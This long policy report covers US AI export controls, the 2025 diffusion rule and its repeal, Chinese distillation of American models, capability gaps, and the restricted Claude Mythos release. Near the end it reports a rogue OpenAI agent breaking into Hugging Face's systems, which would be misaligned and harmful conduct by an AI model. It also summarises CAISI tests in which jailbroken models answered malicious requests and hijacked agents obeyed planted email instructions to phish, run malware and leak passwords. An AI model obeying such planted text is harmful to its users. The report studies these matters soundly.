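In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that sorted the world's countries into three groups. A country's group determined how many advanced AI chips its companies could buy and whether they could hold the weights of the strongest closed American models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that date, and BIS never enforced it, so nobody can measure its effects. Unlike the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, though, the rule set out publicly and in advance what each ally could have.

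### Three groups of countries

The rule began by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the largest closed models to any country, including allies. BIS reasoned that any export of this technology adds some risk of theft, even when the recipient is trustworthy and its government enforces good export controls. The rule then relaxed the requirement by country.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
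|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | 18 countries and territories | No licence once the buyer certifies how it will use them | No licence |
| Middle group | About 120 countries | Small orders with notice to BIS, larger ones up to a national cap, more for validated users | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse, with an exception for American and allied firms |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | More than 20, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Existing strict controls | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

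The favoured allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion, the transfer of goods to legally barred buyers, and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Chip buyers there had to certify that they would not transfer the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model above the rule's size threshold.

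To qualify, a company had to be located in a favoured country, and both it and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or a favoured ally. The Paris subsidiary of a Chinese, Polish or Emirati company therefore did not qualify. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was required.

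For each country in the middle group, orders above the small-order limit counted against a national allocation of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. A data-centre operator that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user by agreeing to security measures that the US government could verify. BIS offered two forms of this status, each with its own quotas. Universal status let a company from the United States or a favoured ally build in many countries, while national status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from the middle group.

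### Entry 4E091

The control on model weights had its own code, 4E091, on the control list. An exporter could work out whether it needed a licence by answering four questions.

1. **Has anyone published the weights?** The usual exclusion for published technology exempted open-weight models. A private model built on an open one was usually exempt too. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it lost the exemption if its developer added a great deal of further training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.
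2. **Did training take at least 10^26 operations?** An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as a multiplication. The count included both the initial training and any later training, as National Law Review explains. Smaller models needed no licence under this entry.
3. **Who will receive the weights, and where?** Companies based in the United States or a favoured ally could often use an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Other recipients needed a licence.
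4. **Is the recipient an employee?** Sharing weights with a foreign colleague would normally be a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured ally, so a Polish engineer at a lab in San Francisco could go on working with its weights.

BIS used training computation because it considered this a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer can also calculate training computation before anyone tests the model. The proxy is weakest for distilled models, which can stay far below the threshold.

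Lawyers disagreed about how BIS would treat licence applications for weights. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* reports that BIS would normally approve exports to the 18 allies and refuse the rest, and ArentFox Schiff read the rule the same way. An account on LexBlog describes a presumption of denial for every application. The difference mattered little to most French or Japanese companies, which could use the exception, but it could have decided whether a Polish-owned company in Paris got a licence.

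### One model in France, Poland and the United Arab Emirates

Suppose an American lab has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to store its weights in Europe and the Gulf, so that customers there get faster answers. Entry 4E091 covers the model because its weights are private and its training exceeded the threshold.

In France, the lab could put the weights in its own data centre or give them to a French company without a licence. The chips for the data centre would also need no licence once the French buyer had made its certification.

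Poland was in the middle group. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception that allowed companies with American or allied headquarters to move closed weights without a licence. The lab could therefore keep the weights in its own Polish facility if it met the additional conditions in the exception's text in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations). It would need a licence to give a copy to a Polish company, and BIS would normally refuse one. The chips would count against Poland's allocation unless the operator had validated status.

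The rule treated the United Arab Emirates the same way as Poland. Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, but its companies had no better claim to American model weights than Emirati companies did.

Under the rule, the lab could also keep the weights in Virginia or Paris and serve customers in Warsaw and Abu Dhabi over the internet without any new restriction.

### Why the rule covered chips and stored weights but not hosted use

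Controls on chips and weights each closed a gap in the other. If the government had restricted only weights, a company in an excluded country could have bought chips and trained its own model. Restricting only chips would have let the company obtain a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train.

The rule also directly linked the controls on chips to those on model weights. Allied chip buyers had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. If a foreign developer trained such a model on chips made with American technology, the weights could fall under American export law. A French lab might therefore have needed US government permission to give its own model to a Polish company.

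Fifty thousand fast chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need 23 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about two months at the speeds that training usually achieves. A middle-group country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model at the threshold. BIS wanted these countries to be able to build anything short of the frontier, and it expected leading developers to keep multiplying the computing power they used. The allocation would have kept these countries from the frontier only if the frontier moved well beyond 10^26 operations.

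BIS did not restrict use through apps and APIs, so that people everywhere could keep using even the most advanced models. This also matched the bureau's earlier opinions on cloud software, which exempted remote use only if the foreign user could not download the software or receive its code, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

The rule did not restrict hosted use, which limited its effect on misuse. Someone in a middle-group country could still ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and a company there could still collect a model's answers for distillation. Only the developer's own safeguards and account checks could prevent this.

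### Arguments for and against the rule

The main argument for the rule was that it offered access in exchange for security. A data-centre operator in Abu Dhabi who wanted a large cluster had a reason to protect it well and let the US government check its security. Security matters more for weights than for chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once.

The worldwide licence requirement was also meant to prevent diversion. When controls cover only some countries, a buyer can avoid them by setting up a company in another. In November 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the middle group, presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). His decision supports the concern about diversion,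 but it supports controls on particular countries better than caps on about 120 of them.

BIS also argued, much as OpenAI had when it released GPT-2 in stages, that slowing the global spread of model weights would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards. As with GPT-4, the benefit would have depended on how developers used that time. The argument was weaker than it had been for GPT-2 or GPT-4, because users around the world would already have access to hosted versions of the models.

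Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the favoured group, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and Estonia. Companies can normally operate across EU borders, but under the headquarters test a Portuguese company could not use the chip exception even for a data centre in Madrid. On the day BIS announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the limits on some member states, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest.

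Nvidia opposed the rule too, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports* reports that chip designers and cloud companies lobbied for months, warning that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. These companies stood to lose sales, and their prediction can't be checked against sales data because the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. But the administration was also worried about Chinese chips, and when it dropped the rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

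Another objection was that exempting open weights undermined the control on closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* makes this argument but finds no clear way to fix the problem, partly because American free-speech law protects the publication of code. If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, withholding closed weights from a country denies it only those months of progress. The control would have been worth more when the gap was wider.

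### The long withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a strategy of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

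The announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) concluded that it should have, and that the 2025 rule would remain legally in effect until the department formally repealed it.

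BIS had tried to start that process earlier in the year. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The delay left exporters unsure which rules applied. An older licence requirement covered chips going to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, and the 2025 rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that companies asked BIS whether this requirement had lapsed too, and BIS told them it had not.

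BIS formally repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026 (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The repeal removed entry 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), along with the national allocations, the validated-user scheme for data centres and the definition of "model weights" (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The entry was therefore still on the control list when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026, although a letter of that kind can impose a licence requirement without such an entry.

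### What replaced it

The November rule controls chips and rented computing power, and adds no new entry for model weights. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide computing power above a set limit to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip speed. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, the main threshold for an advanced chip. Data centres that already exceed the limit for such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

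Advanced chips also need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are going to a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The rule restored the older licence requirements for several other groups of countries. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

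For the lab in the earlier example, the repeal removed the distinction between France and Poland. Neither country now needs a licence for ordinary purchases of advanced chips, while the United Arab Emirates does. The control list does not cover the model's weights for any of the three. A Polish company is formally better off than it would have been under the 2025 rule, but a letter like the one to Anthropic could end its access without warning.

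The Trump administration's main offer to foreign buyers is the American AI Exports Program, based on a July 2025 executive order. It promotes packages of American chips, models and other software that companies put together. The Commerce Department runs the program through an office that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for exporting the technology.

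By July 2026 the US AI export programme had received 78 applications, three times the department's internal estimate, and officials worried that they lacked the staff for this kind of work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that the department chose the first 33 packages in November. From 30 November, companies could apply to pursue particular sales abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) notes that any federal help is conditional.

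*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme to advance American foreign policy rather than simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This criticism applies especially to allies such as France and Poland, whose companies can already buy American chips without a licence. Official backing may make these sales easier, but a Polish ministry that bought a package would still depend on a model that Washington could restrict.

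## Keeping American models from China

American AI companies were blocking Chinese customers well before their government restricted anyone's access to a model. The worry with allies is that a model's capabilities will leak, whereas a rival government could deliberately use them for espionage or war. Chinese laboratories can also use a few million answers from an American model to train a better model of their own. They often publish the weights, so any gains soon become available to everyone, including criminals in countries that Washington was never trying to restrict.

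### Regional blocks and the ownership rule

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from its API. Anthropic bars companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The restrictions on China are largely the companies' own policies, because American export law has mostly not restricted the use of models that run on a provider's servers.

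Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that Chinese companies were evading its ban through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a restricted country. Under this rule, a Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a company headquartered in Shenzhen loses access. A firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder falls below the threshold, although the ban also covers other ownership structures that give control. The rule resembles the headquarters test in the 2025 diffusion framework. It applies to organisations, so it does not in itself exclude a Chinese engineer who works for a French company.

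Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It also warned that such companies could use its models to compete with American and allied technology firms. An executive put the revenue lost to the ban in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

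To enforce a regional block, a provider has to infer where a customer is. It can check the connection's internet address, the country that issued the phone number or payment card, and, for a business, its registration papers. These checks reveal little about who reads the answers. A reseller with a real address and payment card outside China passes all of them and can then sell access to someone in Beijing. Ownership is harder to check than location, because a chain of holding companies can hide the final owner. A provider could demand identity documents from everyone, but it would lose honest customers who object.

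### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers write many prompts in an area where they want their model to improve, such as repairing software.
2. They send the prompts to a stronger model and save its answers, with any reasoning it displays.
3. They throw out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. They train their own model to produce the answers that remain.

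Training the weaker model on finished examples takes much less computing power than having it find good answers by trial and error. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Training a model on an American model's answers does not automatically transfer the American model's safeguards along with its abilities. A collection of good answers about programming contains few refusals, so a model trained on it learns to program, but its developer has to teach it separately what to refuse. Any classifier that screens requests stays on the American company's computers.

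On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, mostly to improve at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek, the best known of the three abroad, made only about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, and sought examples of step-by-step reasoning. The companies used commercial resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

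None of the three companies had publicly answered the accusation when TechInformed reported it. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to the companies. They also measure how much the companies asked, not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic has a stake in that question. In July 2026 it called for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

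There is better evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on American ones, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters pointed out that this could undercut American limits on chip sales, because a developer that can draw on a rival's model needs less computing power of its own.

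### The size of the American lead

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 mostly fall in the lower half of that range. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones in May. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

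| Evaluator | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, all abilities | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, all abilities | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, all abilities | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks | About 4 months, from release dates |
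| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

Each figure is the time between the release of an American model and the release of a later model that performs about as well. It does not predict how long the Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a sharp jump in cyber abilities in April 2026, and AISI says the narrow gap behind earlier models does not predict how soon an open-weight model will make the same jump.

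How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to lag American models depends on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for marking exams to combine the test results. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro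 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is much larger on some tasks than on others. Both models scored at least 96% on three mathematics contests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of moving programs from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Gaps expressed as percentages can therefore be misleading. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. A gap of a few per cent can amount to several months of progress if every good model gets nearly full marks on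 many of the tests.

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks. In a separate set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days.

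The lead matters for safety because it gives defenders time. If a restriction slowed Chinese open-weight developers by three months, hospitals and banks in every country would have three more months to prepare, which would help only if they used the time.

### Separating the effect of chips from the effect of model access

China's shortage of computing power is much larger than the gap between its models and America's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch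 projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Comparing two buildings doesn't fully capture the difference between two countries, because a Chinese developer can split its work between sites or rent chips abroad. The national comparison is similar, though. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They attribute much of the shortfall to export controls, which limit the ways Huawei could increase output. Epoch AI expects the main obstacle to shift by 2028 from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, to the performance of each chip.

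Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this handicap. Efficiency explains part of this, as Bloomberg Intelligence describes them as taking a leaner approach than American companies. Distillation and rented foreign chips probably explain some of the rest, but nobody has published a breakdown of how much each factor contributes.

The evidence that chip controls slow Chinese developers is fairly direct. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. This is the company's own forecast, and such a complete cut-off has not happened.

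There is much less evidence on model-access controls. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks was narrower in mid-2026 than through most of 2025, although Anthropic had tightened its ownership rule in between. The rule did not stop Chinese developers from narrowing the gap. It may still have slowed them, but nobody knows how far they would have got without it. The same is true of the chip controls, which were also in force during that time.

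In November 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and the Commerce Department restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the combination delayed flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, which would take China back to about where it was in 2025. If that happens, it will be hard to say which measure caused it, because both began at the same time.

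The November rule works only through chip exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips directly, including chips already abroad. The House has passed the act, but there is no sign that the Senate has.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, argues for giving priority to chips. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If so, a change in chip policy could outweigh anything companies achieve by closing accounts. Distillation also depends on chips, because the developer still has to train a model on the answers it collects. But blocking accounts costs the government less, and it can hinder a developer that already has enough chips.

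### Tests of the Chinese alternatives

CAISI's tests of Chinese models provide some of the best public evidence on whether the substitutes for American models really have weaker safeguards.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It sent them openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of these requests and the American models to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them, for instance in an email it has to summarise. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users'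 passwords.

Those figures describe a model from May 2025, and later Chinese models did better. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked. The model resisted newly designed attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. It was weaker when the purpose of the work was not stated, and it never refused in ten tasks that required it to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

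Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals simply by asking again. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covers ability, popularity and censorship but gives no jailbreak or hijacking results. CAISI found that model much more likely to repeat Chinese government positions in Chinese than in English.

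Tests that rely on prompts understate the risk from open weights, because whoever runs a model can remove its tendency to refuse. How American and Chinese models compare also depends on how people use them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models with their usual filters and Chinese models with no added filters, as if a customer had downloaded them. A company that used GLM-5.2 through a host with its own filters might get safer results.

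CAISI is not neutral. It shares a department with the export-control bureau, and its duties include working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders also cannot repeat CAISI's private tests, although keeping them private prevents developers from training on the answers.

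Some of CAISI's findings go against that interest. In 2025 it reported that an American model performed as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. AISI, working for another government, agreed that GLM-5.2 was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. The ability measurements are therefore fairly reliable. The claim about weaker safeguards holds for help with cyberattacks and biology, but the 94% figure is a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

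### Whether foreign users switched after June 2026

There appear to be no public figures on whether foreigners moved to Chinese models after the June directive, but the timing made it easy to do so. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. According to Dataconomy, its founder, Jie Tang, described the release as partly a response to recent restrictions on American AI services, which shows that Z.ai saw an opportunity.

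Chinese models were gaining users long before the order. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Popularity varied widely, though. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1. Price is another reason for customers to switch. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

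Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, is one well-documented American user of GLM-5.2. It said it had used the model in July to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems, Baptista and Chen reported. A capable model that runs on a defender's own machines can be valuable during an attack, whatever the model's country of origin.

Even good download figures would be hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 appeared four days after the order and was better than earlier open models, so more people would have tried it even without the order. Researchers would need to compare countries that lost access with similar users who kept it, much as Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian programmers with French and Austrian ones. The United States is the obvious comparison, but American companies may also have switched because they feared the next order. Downloads also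 don't measure use, since one person may download a model and never run it, while a hosting company may download it once and serve thousands of customers.

### Self-reliance and safety cooperation

The main objection to denying China technology is that it gives Chinese companies the motive and the customers to build their own. SemiAnalysis describes Chinese companies adapting to scarce chips by running their models more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some, and suggests that AI development could eventually centre on China. If that happens, the United States will have little left to withhold. The Chinese firm 360 said in June 2026 that its system for finding security flaws in software had matched Anthropic's Mythos.

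Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and that motivation alone is not enough to build one quickly. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because the controls cover what it most needs in order to expand. This argument is good for chips, which require factories and equipment that take years to develop, but weaker for models, because Chinese developers can already make a usable substitute within months. A company that loses its Claude account becomes a possible customer for those developers.

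Access restrictions also affect safety cooperation. American and British testers can download Chinese models and publish what they find, but a Chinese institute that wants to examine Claude faces a regional block. If the institute found a dangerous fault, American users would benefit from hearing about it. Restrictions may also make Chinese developers less willing to share their own findings.

Chinese developers have their own reasons for caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. An American regional block does not prevent the two sides from comparing how they run such tests.

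Governments can exchange test methods, warnings and reports of accidents without giving each other accounts or weights. The 2017 exemption for reporting software flaws follows the same principle. These exchanges would preserve much of the cooperation without much reducing the American lead. But Chinese researchers would still need access to the models to look for faults that American testers have missed.

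## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in software that banks, hospitals and governments depend on. No government had ordered Anthropic to restrict access. The restriction excluded almost everyone, including nearly every company and public body in allied countries, which made it much broader than Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

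### What the model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for security flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked on the files, starting with those rated most likely to contain one. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote up anything it found with a demonstration attack. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The researchers' instructions were about a paragraph long and essentially asked the model to find a security flaw.

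One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the data it sends. To check which of two numbers comes first, it subtracts one from the other and looks at the sign. An attacker could send a number so far out of range that the subtraction overflowed. The number would then test as both below one limit and above a higher one, and the machine would follow a path through the code that should have been impossible, and crash. The thousand runs that found this flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

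Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

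The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than specific training. Other developers were making the same improvements, so Anthropic expected similar models elsewhere before long. Anthropic also had no reliable way to let the public use the model safely. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that no company had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

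### Who had access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

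Reports of the programme's size differ mainly because they describe different dates. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members to join the original 50. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) combined the two groups in reporting that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access. Some of the 200 may not have been using the model by then, because each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

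The figure of 15 countries is slightly too low. Anthropic said the new members alone were in "more than 15 countries" but did not name the countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Some new members were American, which brings the total to 15, so the list left out at least one country.

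Organisations in allied countries waited for access for most of the first two months. Until shortly before the expansion, the only known user outside the United States was Britain's AISI, which tested the model in April. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* also mentions a handful of European partners, so a few may have joined without publicity.

The difference was clearest among banks. Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) reported on 13 May that several American banks already had the model, that Japan's three largest were about to get it, and that Anthropic hoped to add British and European banks. Officials of the Japanese banks had met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the day before. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the American side signalled it would favour giving them access. American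 officials therefore seem to have had some say over foreign access a month before the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive.

The June expansion gave access to Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom from South Korea, the financial networks Swift and Euroclear, NATO, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Of the 14 countries on the newspaper's list, all but India and Switzerland had been favoured allies under the 2025 chip rule. Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Taiwan had also been favoured but were not on the list. Anthropic was choosing organisations rather than countries, and it estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few organisations in a small country matter to that many people, even if an attack on them would be a disaster at home.

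### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

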